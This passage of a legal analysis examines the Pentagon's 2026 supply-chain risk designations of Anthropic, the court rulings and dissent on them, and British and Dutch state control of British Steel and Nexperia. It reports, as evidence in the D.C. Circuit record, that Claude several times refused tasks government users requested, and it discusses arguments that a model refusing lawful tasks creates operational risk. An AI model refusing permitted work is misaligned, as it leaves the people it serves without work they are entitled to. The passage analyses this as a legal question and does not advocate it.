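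The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

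That is a serious point about AI, because a developer's values affect what its model will do, and a model that refuses a lawful task creates a problem for a commander whatever the developer intended. But Congress wrote Section 3252 to require an adversary and an act of subversion, and a well-meaning refusal involves neither. Thayer's argument fits the wording of Section 4713 better, and the institute also made it in the Washington case.

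His argument also assumes that the Pentagon had no other way to remove the risk. But it had begun replacing Claude, and Michael said in June, while Lin's preliminary injunction was in force, that about two-thirds of the move was complete, according to MeriTalk.

### The ordinary ways to drop a supplier

Both sides agreed from the start that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) expressly left it free to move to other AI providers by lawful means, and her final judgment did the same. The usual means are these:

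| Tool | What officials must do | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a contract lapse | Decide not to renew | That contract |
| Ending a contract for convenience | Give notice and pay for the work done | That contract |
| Setting the terms of new contracts | State the requirement, such as "any lawful use", when inviting offers | Every company that wants the work |
| Suspension | Have adequate evidence of misconduct and a need to act at once, then hear the company's reply | New federal contracts, usually for up to a year unless legal proceedings begin |
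| Debarment | Identify a recognised cause, give written notice, and allow the company to respond before deciding | New federal contracts, usually for up to three years |

The third tool would have been the simplest. In January, Hegseth had already ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording, and a company that refused the wording could not win a contract. Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon business without any official calling it an enemy.

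Debarment comes closest to what Trump ordered, but it would probably have failed. The grounds for debarment include fraud, serious breach of contract, and other conduct that casts doubt on a company's fitness as a contractor. Anthropic had kept to its existing contracts and openly refused a new term. The rules also forbid officials from using debarment as punishment.

The government's one fair complaint was that these tools work well against a direct supplier but less well against a subcontractor whose product is built into someone else's. A contractor may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, but commercial off-the-shelf items are exempt, and the ordinary version of Claude might qualify. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem. The Pentagon could also have dealt with the problem by forbidding Claude in the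 products and services that contractors deliver to it, without restricting their other business.

Contractors can challenge even the ordinary tools under *Umbehr* if officials use them to punish speech. But Anthropic would have had a much harder case if the Pentagon had let the contract run out and bought from a supplier that accepted its terms. The Pentagon would have had an obvious commercial reason, and the company would have had few angry public statements by officials to show a judge.

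### The appeal

The government appealed against the preliminary injunction on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026). It did not ask for an emergency stay. Later that month it asked the judges to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had decided the Washington case, and they agreed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government must file a motion on what should happen next within 21 days of the end of that case.

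The Washington case is not over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

The April appeal may be moot by the time the Ninth Circuit takes it up. A preliminary injunction normally ends when the judge issues a permanent one, so the government would also have to appeal the August judgment. The ordinary sixty-day deadline for that appeal was 26 October. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the Washington ruling of 25 September, reported no further action in the California case, but an appeal filed in October could have come too late for that article. If the government did not appeal, Lin's judgment is final, and the Pentagon would have to make a new finding of sabotage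 by an adversary before it could use Section 3252 against Anthropic again.

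## The ban on Anthropic under the government-wide supply-chain law

Judge Lin's judgment cancelled only one of the two designations that Hegseth signed on 3 March. The other relied on Section 4713, and only the D.C. Circuit may review decisions under that section. On 25 September 2026, four weeks after Lin's ruling, a panel of the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon and its contractors must therefore still keep Claude out of the department's work.

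### The 2018 Act

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in December 2018, soon after passing laws restricting Kaspersky and Huawei by name. The Act gave the whole government a standing procedure for excluding suppliers. It contains two separate powers.

One of the law's powers belongs to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from seven agencies, including the White House budget office, the Pentagon and the Justice Department. The council studies suppliers and can recommend that the government exclude a supplier or remove its products. The company gets notice and 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Secretary for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Before 2026, only one such order had become public, in September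 2025.

The other power, Section 4713, lets the head of any agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases without going through the council. It normally works like this:

1. The agency's chief buying and technology officials jointly recommend the exclusion.
2. The agency tells the supplier, gives its reasons as far as security allows, and considers any reply that arrives within 30 days.
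3. The agency head finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".
4. The agency head reports the decision to committees of Congress, and must review it every year.

The agency can then refuse to contract with the supplier and forbid its contractors to use the supplier for the agency's work. If the agency head finds that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and give notice "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Hegseth used this exception.

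An excluded supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, without going through a trial court first. The judges work from the agency's record and may consider classified evidence that the company never sees. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March, the same day it sued in California.

### The refusal of a stay

Two days later Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation while the case went on. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. Their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), left the main legal questions open and relied on the balance of harms. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict" (the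 United States was by then at war with Iran). They also noted that contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, which limited the damage to Anthropic.

The judges agreed to hear the case quickly. By the hearing on 19 May, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic held an "operational veto" over installed copies of Claude. It now said its "true concern" was that Anthropic might build hidden limits into a future version and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them. Anthropic called this "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

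At the hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson saw no evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

On 3 June, after receiving Anthropic's written objections, Hegseth refused to reconsider. Later that month, the court merged a second petition from Anthropic with the first. This helped the government, because the judges were now reviewing a decision that Hegseth had made after hearing from the company.

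Fifteen briefs from outside parties supported Anthropic, including briefs from former military leaders, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Rozenshtein, the law professor who had analysed the Defense Production Act threat. Only one outside party, Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government.

### How the majority read "otherwise manipulate"

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 192 F.4th 537 (D.C. Cir. 2026), and Rao joined him. Most of the case depended on how Section 4713 defines a supply-chain risk. Under that definition, the risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The person must do this "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how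 the product functions.

Anthropic argued that because "manipulate" comes last in a list that begins with sabotage and malice, it should cover only other hostile acts. Katsas disagreed, finding that the word does not consistently imply bad intent in either half of the definition. He read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court.

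Given these meanings, the facts were hardly in dispute. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution that sets out the company's values, and has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Katsas reasoned that such training manipulates the model's design, and that a model that refuses a task denies the user a function. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

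Anthropic's best factual point was that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in an installed model. Katsas answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, because it cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version in training. He thought officials could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The record supported this fear with evidence that Claude had several times refused tasks that government users requested. It also included the executive's question to a contractor, which Michael had cited in his memorandum. According to press reports in the record, the question concerned the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic described the exchange as a misunderstanding. Katsas did not have to decide who was right, since it was enough that the episode had left the Pentagon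 unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

That evidence supports a worry about relying on Claude more than a worry about Anthropic in particular. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. In California the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model. That left distrust of the company, and the majority gave the Defense Secretary extra deference on that judgement because it concerned national security. This has some merit. No set of tests covers every prompt a soldier might type, so a buyer of a model has to trust whoever trained it much more than a buyer of steel has to trust the mill.

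Hegseth also had to show that nothing milder would work. The obvious alternative was to end the contract and buy from someone else. Katsas held that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. Anthropic complained that the designation had branded it a threat to security, but Katsas noted that its valuation had since passed $900 billion, and that ending its contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much. Katsas's argument about contractors is stronger than his argument about reputation, though the Pentagon could also have forbidden contractors to use Claude through terms in its new contracts.

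### Late notice and harmless error

The Pentagon did not send Anthropic a full notice with supporting material until 19 March, about two weeks after the designation. Anthropic replied, and argued in court that no emergency had justified excluding it before hearing its response.

Katsas held that any procedural error was harmless. Courts do not normally undo a decision for an error that made no difference, and Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped, because it had since presented its whole case to Hegseth and lost. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's statement that the company had "already mounted a failed challenge".

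Under this reasoning, an agency that skips notice can easily repair the error by holding the hearing afterwards and standing by its decision. An official who has publicly called a company a danger to the country is unlikely to change his mind a few weeks later. The Pentagon gave up its main factual claim once Anthropic had answered it, but kept the ban. One can read that as proof that the reply was never going to matter, or as a sign that a reply in February might have changed the memorandum.

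The due process claim failed for a related reason. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could give notice after excluding Anthropic because it needed to act quickly. He cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the breakdown in talks. Five weeks earlier, in the Hesai case, other judges of the same court had held that officials need a specific reason to skip advance notice. A war is a more specific reason than any the Pentagon offered against Hesai, and Anthropic got its hearing within weeks, whereas Hesai had never had one. But the Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is odd if the danger could not wait 30 days. This did not persuade Katsas, partly because he regarded the continued work with Anthropic as limited. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls that description "seemingly counterfactual". A better answer for the government would be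 that it needed to keep Claude out of more systems while it replaced the copies it already had.

### Two courts on the same motive

The two courts disagreed on free speech. Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's public advocacy is protected and that the exclusion was a serious penalty. But he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, and held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

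Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the officials' hostile public statements and the timing of the first security concerns. The majority took the ultimatum of 24 February at face value, and Lin's reasoning was always weakest on that point. The majority's account is harder to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The memorandum is some evidence of a link between the company's press statements and its exclusion, even if the refusal was the larger cause.

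The courts also reached different outcomes partly because they had different claims before them. Lin was judging a presidential order and a contractor boycott, neither supported by a security finding, as well as a designation. The D.C. Circuit was judging only a designation, and it thought the Pentagon had met the terms of the statute behind it. In early September the government had urged the judges to treat the cases separately, calling the designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

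### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented on the meaning of the statute, arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the definition. Like Katsas, she started from the list of verbs. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious tampering, she read it as covering other acts of the same kind, which she described as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support for this reading in the Act's legislative history, which pointed to "nefarious actors" who get inside government systems. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* incorrectly describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.

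She objected that the majority's reading leaves the definition with almost no limit. If "manipulate" means only to arrange or control, every manufacturer manipulates its own product, and a contractor that can enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She described the choice facing whoever replaces Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on its product.

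Henderson has the stronger argument. The word "otherwise" usually signals that what follows resembles what came before. Katsas's reading also makes it hard to see why Congress listed sabotage and malicious tampering, since controlling a product's design covers both. The wording does give the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and a company can extract data from its customers out of ordinary greed. A judge who gives more weight to the Pentagon's view of its own security needs could reasonably disagree with Henderson.

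### The two statutes side by side

Katsas did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252, because Congress had worded that law differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, malicious tampering, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious tampering, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
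| Who decides | The Defense Secretary and a few other Pentagon officials | The head of any agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Systems covered | National security systems | The agency's information technology generally |
| Supplier's right to respond | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, or a later hearing if the matter is urgent |
| Milder measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
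| Court | A federal district court, with appeals to the court above it | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Cancelled, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 would be hard to use against an American developer that trains its model to refuse to choose human targets, publishes that rule, and tells the Pentagon about it before signing anything. Officials would first have to call the developer an adversary, which is difficult when it has only stated its terms to a customer. They would then have to show that an openly declared refusal amounts to subversion, and Lin held that it does not.

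On the majority's reading of Section 4713, the developer is a person, its training manipulates the model's design, and each refusal denies the Pentagon a function, so the developer fits the definition whatever its loyalties. Officials would still have to find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, but the court reviews those findings lightly. On Henderson's reading, the result is the same as under Section 3252, because the developer deceived nobody.

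Small changes to the facts matter a good deal:

- **The developer hides the refusal.** This is close to what both laws were written to stop. Henderson would allow the exclusion, and secret tampering would be strong evidence that the developer is an adversary under Section 3252.
- **The limit appears only in the contract.** Section 3252 would still not apply. Section 4713 might, because Katsas relied on Anthropic being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and any company that trains its own models is able to.
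- **The refusal is an accident.** Suppose a model that declines questions about nerve agents also declines a medic's question about the antidote. Nobody intended that, so Section 3252 would not cover it. Section 4713 could, if motive is irrelevant.

All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all pose a supply-chain risk under the statute, and the Defense Secretary chooses which to exclude. If the Pentagon stops trusting a developer that it trusts today, the developer's only legal protections are the findings about necessity and its constitutional claims.

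The ruling has drawn attention in other industries. National Law Review suggests that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a risk, because it can "deny" the government access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the same question about a logistics firm that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection. The logistics example is weaker because the Act covers information technology, but the software example fits the majority's definitions well. An agency would look foolish if it designated a supplier over an unpaid bill, and a court might find the decision arbitrary, but the court could not easily find that the statute's wording rules it out.

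### What the ban covers

The Pentagon's letters applied to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to Mayer Brown (2026), so the ban covers more than the military version of Claude. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products from its own systems passed in early September.

The ban also covers contractors' work for the Pentagon, which affects many more companies. According to National Law Review, it reaches contractors through contract modifications that name Anthropic, requests to certify that they do not use its products, and a standard clause in the federal purchasing rules, FAR 52.204-30. The clause forbids a contractor to supply or use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". It also requires contractors to check a government website for new exclusion orders every three months and to report any banned product within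 three business days of finding it. Officials wrote the clause to carry out orders that follow the council's procedure, so a contractor whose contract has no other term banning Anthropic could argue that an exclusion under Section 4713 does not trigger it. Few are likely to take that risk, because a company that knowingly gives the government a false certificate can owe three times the damage.

The ban leaves a lot alone:

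- Private customers can buy Claude as before, and so can other federal agencies, because Hegseth's decision covers only the Pentagon's purchases.
- A defence contractor can use Claude for its commercial customers, or for work it does for another agency.
- Companies that supply Anthropic, such as the cloud providers that rent it computers, can keep doing so.

It is sometimes unclear what counts as performing the contract. A contractor might run its payroll on software that uses Claude, or its engineers might split their week between a Pentagon project and a commercial one, using the same computers for both. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether to avoid the question. That would produce part of the boycott that Lin had struck down, even though nobody had ordered it.

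Programming is the largest of these uncertain areas. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, according to Mondaq. That assurance concerned the designation that Lin later cancelled. The surviving ban is probably stricter on this point, because using Claude to write code the Pentagon has ordered looks very much like using it in performance of the contract.

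The ban is milder than section 889 was for Huawei's customers, because a contractor can continue to use Claude if it keeps its Pentagon work separate.

### The request for a rehearing

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Michael celebrated the ruling on X, writing that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full court, to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that Hegseth bypassed the Act's safeguards on notice. It also argues that the due process ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents and that the judges ignored "straightforward evidence"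 of retaliation.

Leon Panetta, a former Defense Secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government told the court in its 18 November reply that the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

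That is the government's least convincing argument in the Washington case. The ruling defines a supply-chain risk for every agency and technology supplier. Congress sent all such cases to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can disagree with the ruling, and disagreement between appeals courts is the usual reason the Supreme Court takes a case. If the full D.C. Circuit declines to rehear the case, the panel's reading may stand for years.

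Full-court rehearings are rare and require a majority vote of the active judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely in this case. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Democratic presidents appointed most of the court's active judges, and Henderson's dissent already sets out a textual argument they could adopt. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. If the court grants it, the panel's decision would ordinarily lose its force, but the ban would continue unless the judges also suspended it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

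### Congress

Congress has changed neither statute since the designations. Representative Liccardo's amendment, which failed in committee in March, would have restricted such blacklisting through the Defense Production Act. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on AI suppliers to the Pentagon, but the bill covers reporting incidents, not excluding suppliers.

Congress could fix Section 4713 with a short amendment. It could replace "any person" with "an adversary", as in Section 3252, or put "maliciously" before "manipulate". Either change would have a drawback, because agencies sometimes need to remove a supplier that is careless but not hostile, such as one that lets criminals tamper with its updates. A narrower amendment could say that a limit on use is not a supply-chain risk if the supplier has disclosed it in its contract. The Pentagon could still reject the contract.

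Trump could veto a separate bill, so the new Congress would do better to put the change in the annual defence act. Presidents rarely veto that act, and when Trump did in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days. If nothing changes, the 2018 Act expires at the end of 2033.

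## British Steel and Nexperia: state control outside the United States

Anthropic could argue in two American courts that the Pentagon had gone beyond the powers Congress gave it. A company in Britain can make the same argument about a minister, but a government with a majority in Parliament can respond by passing a new law giving the minister that power. In April 2025 the British government passed a law in a single day to stop British Steel's Chinese owner from closing a steelworks. Later that year the Dutch government sought control over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, under a 1952 law that no minister had used before.

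### Britain's one-day Act

British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe, in northern England, has the country's last two blast furnaces. The Chinese company Jingye bought the business in 2020 for £70 million, and by 2025 the furnaces were losing £700,000 a day, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. Jingye was considering closing them, and ministers said it had stopped ordering enough raw materials. A furnace that cools down may never work again, so Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025, and both houses passed an emergency bill that day.

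The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act* (2025) lets a minister give a steel company directions if it has stopped using equipment in England, or might stop, and he thinks the public interest requires it to continue. He can order the company to run a furnace in a certain way, sign contracts, appoint managers or pay a particular supplier. If the company disobeys, or he thinks it might, he can do anything with the equipment that the company could do, and enter the site by force. A director who disobeys without a reasonable excuse risks two years in prison. A parent company commits an offence if it deliberately obstructs its subsidiary.

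The Act is less generous to owners than American law. The minister may pay compensation but does not have to, and he can recover the cost of running the equipment from the company or from others in its group. In the American coal case of 1951, the government had to pay for at least the losses its own decisions had caused.

Jingye still owned British Steel. Transferring ownership would have required rules on the price, the debts and the staff, and the Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?* points out that there may be no time to settle these in an emergency bill. Ministers were also still hoping for a commercial deal. But while Jingye remained the owner, taxpayers were financing its company, and by May 2026 the government had put in £484 million of working capital.

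### From control to ownership

The talks with Jingye failed to produce terms that ministers considered good value. The government introduced a nationalisation bill on 14 May 2026, it became law on 15 July, and the state took over British Steel the next day. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), the minister Blair McDougall apologised that the regulations had taken effect before Parliament saw them. He said the government had to act outside working hours because of commercial and diplomatic sensitivities.

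The Act applies to any British steelmaker. The Senedd's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026), written for the Welsh parliament, goes through the bill as introduced. Ministers could take either a company's shares or its property if they considered this necessary in the public interest, which includes defence, infrastructure and the economy. The power would last two years, but ministers could extend it. Several clauses would be just as useful for taking over an AI developer:

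- Ministers could override contract terms that let a supplier or lender leave when the owner changes.
- They could change the company's contracts with outsiders, on reasonable payment.
- The former parent and its other companies would have to keep providing the services the business needs, also for reasonable payment.
- Ministers could take assets from a connected company, for example if the parent held something the business could not run without.

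With similar clauses for AI, a state that took over a developer could hold a cloud company to its contract with that developer, at least if British law governed the contract.

Ministers chose to take British Steel's property rather than its shares, through the British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026. A government that buys a company's shares gets all its debts, whereas a property transfer can leave some of them behind. In September the government also announced plans to acquire Speciality Steel UK, a steelmaker already in liquidation.

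### How little a European state may pay

Britain and the Netherlands are both bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 1 of its First Protocol protects the possessions of people and companies. A state may take them only in the public interest and under the law, and must strike a fair balance between the interests of the public and the owner. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but according to the Institute for Government, a judge can declare that an Act breaches the Convention. Ministers do not have to change the law in response, but the owner can then go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. British judges can also review regulations made under an Act, and overturn them if they are irrational or exceed the powers the Act grants.

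The United States has to pay an owner what a willing buyer would have paid. The European standard is looser. When Britain nationalised shipbuilders and aircraft makers in 1977, Parliament priced their shares at what they would have fetched on the stock exchange in the six months to February 1974. The early date kept the threat of nationalisation from distorting the price, but by the time the state took the companies, prices had risen sharply and some of the businesses had grown. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), the owners argued that they had received only a fraction of the true value. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them. It held that payment must normally bear a reasonable relation to value, but that a programme of economic reform can justify paying less than the full market price, and that it would accept Parliament's judgement unless that was manifestly without reasonable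 foundation.

The same formula could let a state take over an AI developer very cheaply. A parliament that priced Anthropic at its February 2026 value would pay less than a quarter of what the company was worth in December. It would get that discount without going back three years, as Britain did in 1977. A court might well find that too little, but *Lithgow* sets no minimum figure.

Parliament nationalised the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, and its shareholders got nothing. The bank had survived on emergency loans from the Bank of England since September 2007. The law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support and could not go on trading, so he found the shares worthless. The shareholders argued that the bank's assets had exceeded its debts. In *SRM Global Master Fund v Treasury* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that they had no right to value that existed only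 because taxpayers had kept the bank going. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint in 2012.

This does not let a state take a valuable business for free. In 2000 the Strasbourg court found a violation because Greece had taken the former king's estates without paying. It held that only exceptional circumstances could justify a complete lack of compensation. Northern Rock's shareholders got nothing because the law required their shares to be valued without the state support that gave them value.

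On compensation, British Steel looks more like Northern Rock than the Greek estates. McDougall told the Commons that the company had been running at a loss for some time, that an independent valuer would decide on compensation, and that the amount "could be nil". Parliament also required the valuer to take environmental and safety liabilities into account, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. These liabilities could lower the valuation substantially, since cleaning up an old steelworks can cost more than the steelworks is worth.

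Jingye has another argument because it is foreign. The First Protocol also requires states to respect "the general principles of international law", and in *Lithgow* the court held that these protect only foreign owners. International law has traditionally been stricter about payment, and Britain's 1986 investment treaty with China promises Chinese investors the real value of what the state takes. *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026) reports that Jingye says it has started negotiations under investment treaties and may go to arbitration. Jingye complained that Britain would offer "almost zero compensation", and in a statement of 25 August it demanded payment for all its losses (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*). The law firm quoted in Browne Jacobson's *British Steel nationalisation plans* thinks the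 state's own spending on the company may limit the claim. The treaty does not rule that out, since the real value of a company that cannot pay its bills may also be close to zero. American investors in a trillion-dollar AI developer would have a far better case.

The Convention gives a state more freedom to control property than to take it. When a state only controls property, judges ask whether the restriction is proportionate, and the owner often gets no compensation. The 2025 steel Act and the Dutch order over Nexperia probably both count as control.

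### Britain's power over the sale of AI companies

Britain also has a permanent law on who may buy sensitive businesses, the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Anyone who wants more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sectors must first get the government's approval, and a sale without it is void. AI is one of the sectors, but the 2021 regulations cover only AI for identifying or tracking people and things, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. They would probably cover a developer whose general model finds flaws in software. Ministers can also review deals outside these sectors, usually for up to five years afterwards. They can block a deal, attach conditions, or make the buyer sell what it has bought.

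The British government can use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 against domestic buyers as well as foreign ones, whereas CFIUS, its American counterpart, can review only foreign ones. The Act also covers purchases of assets, including valuable information or techniques, and a licence can count as a purchase. Ministers first used it to block a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. A licence for model weights could fall under the same rule. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory it had taken over the year before.

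Courts have so far given ministers wide discretion under the National Security and Investment Act. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by LetterOne, an investment firm that had to sell a small broadband company because of its links to sanctioned Russian businessmen. The Act poses little risk to a developer that is not for sale, because ministers need a transaction to review. They could not use it to make a company supply the armed forces, for example.

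### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which lets ministers give companies orders so that essential goods do not run out in an emergency. No minister had invoked the act since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

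The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gives "serious governance shortcomings" as the minister's stated reason. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs issued order against Nexperia over governance concerns* reports that officials had indications that the chief executive was moving assets and intellectual property to a foreign entity. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, and the minister could block or reverse its decisions. Ordinary production continued. Officials did not run the company, although news reports described the order as the state seizing control. Their power was closer to the veto that Trump holds over US Steel. According to the encyclopedia article *Goods Availability Act*, an owner who loses money under such an order can negotiate compensation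 with the minister, and a special commission sets the amount if they cannot agree.

Wingtech lost much more in a separate court case. Nexperia's European managers had taken the case to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes over how Dutch companies are run. In October 2025 the judges suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent administration. Wingtech remained the owner but could no longer choose the management.

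China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finishes most of the company's chips. Honda had to halt some production, and Mercedes-Benz was among the carmakers looking for alternatives, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing lifted the ban after Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called China's steps to restore supplies "a show of goodwill".

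The suspension did not help Wingtech in court. China could bargain with a minister over car parts, but the court was ruling on how Nexperia, a Dutch company, had been run. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept its earlier measures in place (Evertiq, 2026, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance*). The judges found that the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and they saw signs that Zhang had changed its strategy without internal consultation because he expected sanctions.

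Both sides have since taken the fight to other courts:

- In September Wingtech said it was seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).
- A Chinese court has frozen $318 million of Nexperia's assets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.
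- Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, which it accuses of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).
- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

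By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 per cent of their value that year (Yicai Global, 2026, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*), though Wingtech still owned Nexperia. The Dutch measures gave Europeans control of the head office but not of the factory in China. The Chinese unit has ignored instructions from the headquarters in Nijmegen, which has stopped sending it silicon wafers.

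### China and the sale of Manus

China has gone further than either European country in extending state control to a company based abroad. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was paying about $2 billion for Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research. Manus had started in China but had already moved its headquarters and most of its operations to Singapore.

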